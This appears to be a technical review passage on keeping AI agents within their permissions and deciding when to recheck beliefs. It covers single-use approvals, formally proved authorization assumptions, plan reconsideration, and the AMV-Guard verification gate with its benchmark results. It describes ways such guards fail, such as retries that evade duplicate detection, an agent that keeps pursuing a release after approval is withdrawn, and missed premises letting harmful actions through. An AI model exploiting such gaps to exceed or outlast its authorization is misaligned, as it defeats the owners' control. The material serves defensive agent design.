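Using a reservation once doesn't always mean that the task happens once. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent with permission to buy one item whose request times out. The purchase may have gone through, so retrying could buy a second item. A service can recognise a repeated request if it has the same identifier as the first, but an agent may respond to the timeout by rewording the order or switching to another shop, and the new request won't match. Withdrawing the permission blocks the retry but doesn't show whether the first order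 succeeded. Zhou and Zhang recommend treating the item as possibly bought until the shop confirms either way.

By default, commit-time authorization doesn't prevent this second purchase, because the original approval remains valid after use. To prevent it, the policy has to state that the approval covers one purchase, and the service has to use up the approval along with the reservation.

### What the proofs assume

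Santos-Grueiro proved the main properties of the design in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The proofs show that an accepted justification is always complete, that every recorded change had an accepted justification when it took effect, and that nobody can use a reservation twice or for a different effect. The proofs depend on conditions that an organisation itself has to meet.

| Assumption | How the release could go wrong without it |
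|---|---|
| The policy lists every fact that matters | Approvals lapse during a security incident, but nobody put this rule in the policy |
| The services that issue claims are honest and never reuse an identifier | The approval service attaches Monday's approval to Thursday's code |
| Every protected action goes through the check | A colleague's script copies files straight to the production server |
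| The check and the change are one step | The service checks the approval, spends ten minutes uploading, and then publishes |

Lean also confirmed counterexamples where dropping a condition allows a forbidden change. The first assumption is the same one Reiter's solution to the frame problem needed. If an entry is missing, the service will keep treating the approval as valid.

Honesty in the second assumption means only that a service reports its own records correctly, so it doesn't help if a withdrawal of permission never reached those records.

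The proofs cover a mathematical model, not the Python programs in the experiments. They leave out crash recovery and take for granted that nobody can forge a signature. Neither of the two prototypes that use reservations fully meets the second assumption. In one, the ticket's version comes from what the agent observed instead of from the approval's own record, although the two versions always matched in the tests.

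Shu, the developer of another rival system, rebuilt the design and reported that 44.5% of its commits in a set of attacks were invalid, compared with none for CONTINUITY. Santos-Grueiro responds that Shu's version used a different policy and final check, and that the attacks also tested other properties. The proofs apply only when the policy and final check meet certain conditions, so Shu's result doesn't contradict them, but it shows how much can go wrong when someone else implements the design.

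## Deciding when to check again before acting

Services can check every permission at the commit point, whatever the action. Checking every fact this way is harder because the release agent may hold hundreds of notes, and each lookup takes time. The agent therefore needs a rule for choosing which notes to recheck.

### Why plans should resist reconsideration

The philosopher Michael Bratman argued that plans are useful partly because people don't keep reopening them. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) applies this idea to machines. Reasoning takes time, so if an agent weighed all its options at every moment, the world might change and invalidate its assumptions before it reached a conclusion. A plan removes most of this work. Someone who plans to attend a meeting only has to work out how to get there. They can ignore options that would make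 them miss it and arrange the rest of the day assuming they will be there.

A plan can do this only if it is fairly stable. But agents make plans with incomplete information, so they sometimes have to reconsider them. Bratman and colleagues' design has two mechanisms. A compatibility filter discards options that conflict with existing plans before the agent spends time on them. A filter override lists the circumstances in which the agent considers a conflicting option anyway. The agent is cautious when a conflicting option triggers the override, and bold when it doesn't.

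Their example is a robot called Rosie, which goes to repair a computer display. Rosie assumes the picture tube has burnt out and brings a new one.

| What Rosie finds | What Rosie does | Was it worth it? |
|---|---|---|
| The contrast is turned off | Reconsiders and turns it up | Yes, this is much cheaper than a new tube |
| The old tube is repairable | Reconsiders and repairs it | No, repair is only slightly better and the decision took too long |
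| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | Reconsiders and replaces it as planned | No, the decision changed nothing |
| There is a spare tube of a worse kind | Ignores it | Yes |
| There is a slightly better spare, and comparing the two would be easy | Ignores it | No |
| There is a slightly better spare, but comparing the two would delay important work | Ignores it | Yes |

No override handles every case correctly. If Rosie always considers alternatives to an expensive tube, it will sometimes waste time, and if it never compares similar tubes, it will sometimes miss a better one. Bratman and colleagues also point out that a perfect override, which would reopen a plan only when this led to a worthwhile change, would make deliberation unnecessary, because the agent might as well switch to the new option whenever the override triggered.

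The release agent's override could list merges, server moves and withdrawals of approval, though it would respond only to those that the agent notices.

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is choice with commitment*, give exact conditions for dropping a goal. An agent has a persistent goal $p$ if it wants $p$ to become true, believes that $p$ isn't true yet, and keeps the goal until it believes either that $p$ has come true or that it never will:

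$$\text{drops the goal } p \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{Bel}(p) \lor \mathrm{Bel}(\Box\lnot p)$$

Here $\mathrm{Bel}$ means that the agent believes something, and $\Box\lnot p$ means that $p$ will never be true.

Under these conditions alone, the release agent would keep pursuing the release after the owner withdraws approval, because the release has neither happened nor become impossible. The theory also lets an agent make an intention depend on its other beliefs and goals. If the release agent's goal depends on believing that the owner wants the release, the agent can drop the goal when it learns that the owner has changed their mind.

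### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

How often an agent should reconsider its plan depends on how quickly its surroundings change. *Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) presented a simulated grid for comparing strategies for when to reconsider. *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) used a simplified Tileworld to compare bold agents, which finish their current plan before reconsidering, with cautious agents, which reconsider at every opportunity. The experiments showed that sticking to a plan can be useful.

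Schut and Wooldridge (2001) retested both strategies and added a third in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*. Their agent moves one square at a time on a grid 20 squares wide and scores points by reaching holes. A new hole appears every 60 to 240 time steps and lasts for 240 to 960. The main variable is dynamism, the speed of the world relative to the agent, which ranges from 1 to 80. Planning takes 0, 1, 2 or 4 time steps. There are 25 trials of 15,000 time steps each. An agent's effectiveness is its score divided by the highest score it could have achieved.

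When planning took no time, bold agents did better than cautious ones up to a dynamism of about 28, and worse above that. When planning took four steps, the delay hurt cautious agents most, because they replanned after every move.

The third agent decides as it goes. It heads for the nearest hole it knows of and continues without reconsidering as long as

$$\text{distance to that hole} < \frac{\text{average distance to a square on the grid}}{\text{expected number of new holes since it last reconsidered}}$$

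For example, if the average distance is 10 squares and two holes have probably appeared, the limit is 5 squares. An agent with 4 squares left keeps going, while one with 8 squares left stops to reconsider, because one of the new holes may well be closer. The limit falls as more holes appear, so the agent reconsiders more often in a fast-changing world.

When planning took no time, this adaptive agent beat both of the others at every level of dynamism. As planning time increased, its effectiveness came close to the bold agent's, but it made far fewer moves. It also reconsidered sooner when planning took longer, because the world had more time to change before the agent started moving.

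Schut and Wooldridge told the adaptive agent how often holes appear, and this rate never changed. The agent could also see the whole grid, so planning took effort but looking did not. The release agent has nearly the opposite problem, because it can put a new address into a command with almost no effort but has to find out that the address has changed.

The philosopher Cariani objects that existing rules for reconsidering, when they are detailed enough to use at all, are either too specific to one task or need too much computation. The rule about holes is clearly too specific.

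### Listing what the rest of a plan needs

Reconsidering takes less work if the agent knows which facts the rest of its plan depends on. In *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) track these facts for a robot that pushes boxes between rooms. They note that making a new plan after every step would remove many of the problems of acting in the real world, but would take too much work. Instead, they store each plan in a triangle table, which shows which facts each step needs and where those facts come from.

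Their planning program, STRIPS, proves that each step will be possible when the robot reaches it, and the table marks the facts that these proofs use. This is the table for a simple version of the release:

| Step | Needed from the start | Supplied by step 1 | Supplied by step 2 | Supplied by step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Run the tests | The test machine works | | | |
| 2. Publish | The stored address is production's; the owner has approved | The current code passes | | |
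| 3. Email customers | The mailing list is current | | The new version is live | |
| Goal | | | The new version is live | Customers know about it |

The facts an agent needs to finish from a given step are those in that step's row and every row below it, except any that this step or a later one will supply. Fikes and colleagues call this set a kernel. The kernel for step 2 contains the address, the approval, the test result and the mailing list, while the kernel for step 3 contains only the mailing list and the fact that the new version is live. After publishing, the agent can therefore stop tracking the server's address.

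After each step, PLANEX, the program that carries out the plans, checks the kernels backwards from the goal's until it finds one that is true. If that is the goal's kernel, PLANEX stops. If it is an earlier kernel, PLANEX carries out the step that kernel belongs to. If no kernel is true, it requests a new plan. *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) describes an early version of PLANEX.

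For the release agent, this would work as follows:

- If a colleague has already published the new version, the kernel for step 3 is true, and the agent goes straight to the email.
- If someone merges new code that the owner's approval also covers, the kernel for step 2 is false but the one for step 1 is true, so the agent reruns the tests.
- If the merge also ends the approval, no kernel is true, and the agent needs a new plan that includes asking the owner.

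PLANEX compares each kernel with the robot's own model of the world. If that model contains an outdated address, the kernel for step 2 will still look true. An agent can therefore use a triangle table to identify which facts to check, but not to decide whether checking them is worth the effort.

### The same address for two parcels

Whether an agent should check a belief again depends on what it is about to do. In *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent with a stored delivery address that the user supplied sixty days ago. Nothing has contradicted the address, and the agent's recorded confidence in it is 0.72. If the agent is sending routine printed documents, checking the address is more trouble than the occasional mistake. If it is sending something valuable, it should confirm the address first, and decline to send the item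 if it can't.

The note is identical in both cases, so any score based only on the note's age, source or confidence has to treat them alike. Wang and colleagues' alternative, action-conditioned verification, starts from a proposed action and decides which of its premises to check. This October 2026 paper separates three groups of memories:

- Relevant memories concern the same subject as the task. A search of the memory typically returns these.
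- Action-supporting memories are ones that the action relies on to be correct.
- Critical memories are action-supporting ones where an error would materially change the harm done by the action.

Suppose an agent has to send two parcels to the same customer, one of them valuable. A note that the customer complained about an earlier delivery may be relevant, but the parcels will arrive whether or not the note is true. Both deliveries do depend on the customer's address. An error in the address matters much more for the valuable parcel, so the agent should spend most of its checking effort on confirming the address before sending that parcel.

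### What a check is worth

The value of information is how much a piece of information is expected to improve the result of a decision. Suppose an agent can either proceed with an action or decline it. Let $p$ be the probability that the premise is false, $\theta$ the cost of proceeding when it is false, and $\kappa$ the cost of declining. The expected cost of the better choice is

$$V(p) = \min(p\,\theta,\; \kappa)$$

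A check with cost $c$ returns a result $o$, after which the agent has a new probability $p_o$. The net value of the check is

$$\text{value} = V(p) - \big(c + \mathbb{E}_o[V(p_o)]\big)$$

where $\mathbb{E}_o$ is the average over possible results, weighted by how likely they are. The check is worth making if this value is positive.

Suppose there is a 0.2 chance that the address is wrong. A check is right 90% of the time, whether the address is right or wrong. The check can confirm the address or contradict it:

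$$P(\text{confirms}) = 0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$$

$$P(\text{contradicts}) = 0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.26$$

If the check confirms the address, the chance that the address is wrong falls to $0.02/0.74$, or about 2.7%. If the check contradicts it, the chance rises to $0.18/0.26$, or about 69%.

Now suppose that a wrong address costs 100. If the agent sends the parcel without checking, its expected loss is $0.2 \times 100 = 20$. If it checks but sends the parcel whatever the result, its expected loss from a wrong address is

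$$0.74 \times \frac{0.02}{0.74} \times 100 + 0.26 \times \frac{0.18}{0.26} \times 100 = 2 + 18 = 20$$

The agent knows more after the check, but the parcel is just as likely to go astray. The check helps only if one of the possible results would change what the agent does. Wang and colleagues show that this holds for any check that doesn't itself change the world. This matters to designers because an obvious way to score a check is by how much it reduces the risk of the planned action. That reduction is zero on average, so an agent using this score would never have a reason to check.

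### When to proceed, check or decline

Suppose that declining costs 10 and the check costs 1. If the agent checks and follows the result, it sends the parcel to a wrong address with probability 0.02 and declines with probability 0.26. The three options have these expected costs:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{proceed:} &\quad 0.2\,\theta \\
\text{check:} &\quad 1 + 0.02\,\theta + 0.26 \times 10 = 3.6 + 0.02\,\theta \\
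\text{decline:} &\quad 10
\end{aligned}$$

Proceeding and checking cost the same when $0.2\,\theta = 3.6 + 0.02\,\theta$, so $0.18\,\theta = 3.6$ and $\theta = 20$. Checking and declining cost the same when $3.6 + 0.02\,\theta = 10$, so $\theta = 6.4/0.02 = 320$. The agent should therefore proceed if $\theta$, the cost of a wrong address, is below 20, check if it is from 20 up to 320, and decline if it is 320 or more.

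| Cost of a wrong address | Proceed | Check and follow the result | Decline | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 3.7 | 10 | Proceed |
| 100 | 20 | 5.6 | 10 | Check |
| 300 | 60 | 9.6 | 10 | Check |
| 500 | 100 | 13.6 | 10 | Decline |

Even a free check is useless when the loss from a wrong delivery would be very small or very large. If the loss would be below about 14.4, the agent should send the parcel even if the check contradicts the address, because a 69% chance of that loss is still better than paying 10 to decline. If it would be above 370, the agent should decline even if the check confirms the address, because a 2.7% chance of that loss is worse than paying 10. Between each of these limits and the nearer of the two thresholds, the check could change the decision, but its expected benefit is less than its cost of 1.

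If a check is imperfect, raising the stakes always eventually makes it better for the agent to decline without checking. A perfect check remains better than declining at any higher stakes, provided the loss from running it is small enough. In this example, the expected loss with a perfect check would be $1 + 0.2 \times 10 = 3$ however bad a mistake was, compared with 10 for declining. If running the perfect check caused a loss of 8 or more, it would never be worth using.

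The threshold of 320 also assumes that only one check is available. Suppose a mistake costs 500 and the agent can make a second check, with the same cost and reliability, whose errors are independent of the first. It makes the second check only if the first confirms the address, and sends the parcel only if both do:

| Part of the cost | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First check | 1 | 1.00 |
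| Second check, if the first confirms | 0.74 × 1 | 0.74 |
| Declining after either check contradicts the address | (0.26 + 0.09) × 10 | 3.50 |
| A wrong address that both checks confirm | 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 500 | 1.00 |
| Total | | 6.24 |

This is better than declining for 10, although neither check is worth making alone. The independence assumption matters because reading the same outdated wiki page twice gives no more evidence than reading it once.

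An agent that considers each action separately can also check too little. Suppose three steps of a plan rely on the same address, a mistake in each step causes a loss of 15, and declining any step ends the plan with a loss of 10. The loss from a mistake in each step is below the threshold of 20, so the agent would never check, and its expected loss would be $3 \times 0.2 \times 15 = 9$. Over the whole plan, a wrong address causes a loss of 45, so checking at the start would reduce the expected loss to $3.6 + 0.02 \times 45 = 4.5$. A triangle table could help the agent spot such cases by showing which later steps need the address.

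### How AMV-Guard chooses its checks

Wang and colleagues built AMV-Guard, a program that applies these ideas between an agent's planning and its actions. It lets an action through without assessment if it doesn't change anything. For other actions, it proceeds as follows:

1. A language model and a set of rules about the agent's tools each propose the premises behind the action.
2. A statistical model estimates how likely each remembered fact is to be wrong. It uses the note's age, source, conflicts with other notes and the agent's own confidence, among other features.
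3. AMV-Guard calculates the value of each available check and makes the most valuable one, provided its value is positive. If no single check is worthwhile, it looks for a useful pair.
4. It updates the probabilities after each result and chooses again.
5. When no further check is worth making, it allows the action if the expected loss and the probability of harm are both low enough. Otherwise, it declines.

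If AMV-Guard estimates at least a 95% probability that a required premise is false, it returns the evidence to the agent, which can propose a different action.

The statistical model is necessary because the agent's own confidence is unreliable. The average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy fell from 0.319 to 0.082 after training. When AMV-Guard used the raw confidence instead, 65.83% of cases were harmful approvals.

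On the development data, AMV-Guard allowed only 17% of safe actions when it considered one check at a time, compared with 100% when it could also consider pairs of checks. Adding pairs raised the average cost of checking from 0.059 to 1.213, because the one-check version usually calculated that checking was not worthwhile and declined.

### Results on familiar tasks

The main test used ToolSandbox, a set of simulated tools for tasks such as sending messages and changing phone settings. An agent stored facts in one session, and in most cases the researchers then changed part of the environment without telling the agent. The agent proposed an action from memory, and each method decided what to do with it. The researchers ran each of the 640 test cases three times, with different random results from the checks.

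The comparison included two earlier methods, EnvProbe and Calibrate-Then-Act. EnvProbe checks beliefs based on their age, uncertainty and importance to the task, while Calibrate-Then-Act weighs the cost of getting information against its benefit. The static version of AMV-Guard has the same estimates as the full version but doesn't adjust its choice of checks as results come in.

| Method | Harmful actions approved | Average checking cost | Cases allowed to proceed | Tasks completed | Runs ending in harm |
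|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always proceed | 66.67% | 0 | 100% | 68.23% | 68.75% |
| Check everything | 23.67% | 1.976 | 62.67% | 74.58% | 28.02% |
| EnvProbe | 49.00% | 2.018 | 87.00% | 74.48% | 52.19% |
| Calibrate-Then-Act | 63.61% | 0.123 | 96.89% | 67.71% | 65.89% |
| Static version | 0% | 1.843 | 38.83% | 72.34% | 6.82% |
| AMV-Guard | 0% | 1.219 | 44.17% | 73.91% | 7.03% |

Adapting lowered AMV-Guard's checking cost by 33.9% compared with the static version. It didn't improve safety, since neither version approved a harmful action. The policy that checked everything still approved many harmful actions, because it didn't apply AMV-Guard's risk limits after checking. Declining actions that were too risky seems to have mattered at least as much as checking.

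Two thirds of the agents' original actions were harmful, which helps explain why AMV-Guard allowed only 44.17% of cases to proceed. It allowed all of the safe third, and in roughly another 11% of cases it approved a new action after the agent had replanned. In 31.83%, the agent finished without needing an approved action, and in the remaining 24%, AMV-Guard declined. A deployed agent would presumably propose safe actions much more often, so these percentages are a poor guide to how often the program would interrupt normal work.

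Adapting the checks also reduced their cost with two other language models, by 42.3% for Qwen3.5-27B and 58.9% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. But with DeepSeek, the agent completed 70.16% of tasks, compared with 74.79% under the static version, and harm rose from 14.27% to 15.78%.

In a separate experiment, the researchers kept the action and the memory the same and changed only how much harm a mistake would do. AMV-Guard checked again before acting in none of the low-stakes cases, 15.8% of the medium-stakes cases and 62.8% of the high-stakes cases. It approved no harmful high-stakes actions, whereas a version that ignored the stakes approved them in 64.2% of cases. At medium stakes, however, AMV-Guard also approved harmful actions in 64.2% of cases. It was designed to tolerate small losses, so the result depends heavily on which losses the designer counts as small.

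### Harm that the gate doesn't prevent

Although AMV-Guard approved none of the harmful actions it was scored on, 7.03% of runs still ended in harm. In 40 of the 640 test cases, the agent's first action was wrong for the task or didn't match what the user wanted. The researchers excluded these cases when they scored AMV-Guard's approvals but included them in the overall harm rate. For example, an agent might message the wrong friend even though it has the correct phone numbers for both friends, and checking the number wouldn't prevent that mistake.

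Harm occurred in 45 runs (7.03% of 640), so these 40 cases can't account for all of it. At least five harmful runs must have started with an action the gate could assess. The score for harmful approvals covers only the agent's original action, so the other harm may have come from actions the agent proposed after replanning.

AMV-Guard did less well on AppWorld, a set of simulated apps. The researchers ran 100 tasks there, once with accurate memories and once with stale ones. They recalibrated AMV-Guard but transferred only its method for deciding whether to check, proceed or decline. Each action had a single combined premise and a single combined check, so the experiment didn't test the whole system.

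| Method on AppWorld | Harmful actions approved | Safe actions allowed | Average checking cost | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always proceed | 18.95% | 100% | 0 | 35.5% |
| Static version | 8.42% | 72.63% | 2.655 | 30.5% |
| AMV-Guard | 7.89% | 70.53% | 2.090 | 28.0% |

Checking cost 21.3% less than with the static version, but the agent completed slightly fewer tasks. The differences in safety and task completion between the two versions are small compared with the uncertainty from 100 tasks. Compared with no gate, AMV-Guard more than halved harmful approvals but blocked nearly 30% of safe actions.

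AMV-Guard can only check premises that have been proposed, so it also depends on finding the right ones. The researchers tested this on four kinds of action, with 160 actions of each kind.

| Kind of action | Critical premises found | Harmful actions approved |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tools and data formats | 100% | 0% |
| New kinds of tools | 95.91% | 8.23% |
| New subject areas and data formats | 92.45% | 15.19% |
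| Instructions in loosely structured language | 94.97% | 10.13% |

When 4% to 8% of the critical premises were missing, harmful approvals reached 8% to 15%. The rules about tools were complete for familiar cases, but they found only 12.58% of the critical premises for new tools or subject areas and none in loosely structured language. In those cases, the program relied almost entirely on the language model. If the release agent's list of premises left out the server's address, AMV-Guard could calculate that no further check was worthwhile and let the agent publish to the old machine.

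The calculation also needs a cost for each kind of mistake, which someone may have to enter by hand. In the parcel example, if a wrong address really costs 150 but the designer enters 15, the agent will send the parcel without checking. Its expected loss will be 30, instead of 6.6 with a check, and nothing in its memory will reveal the error.
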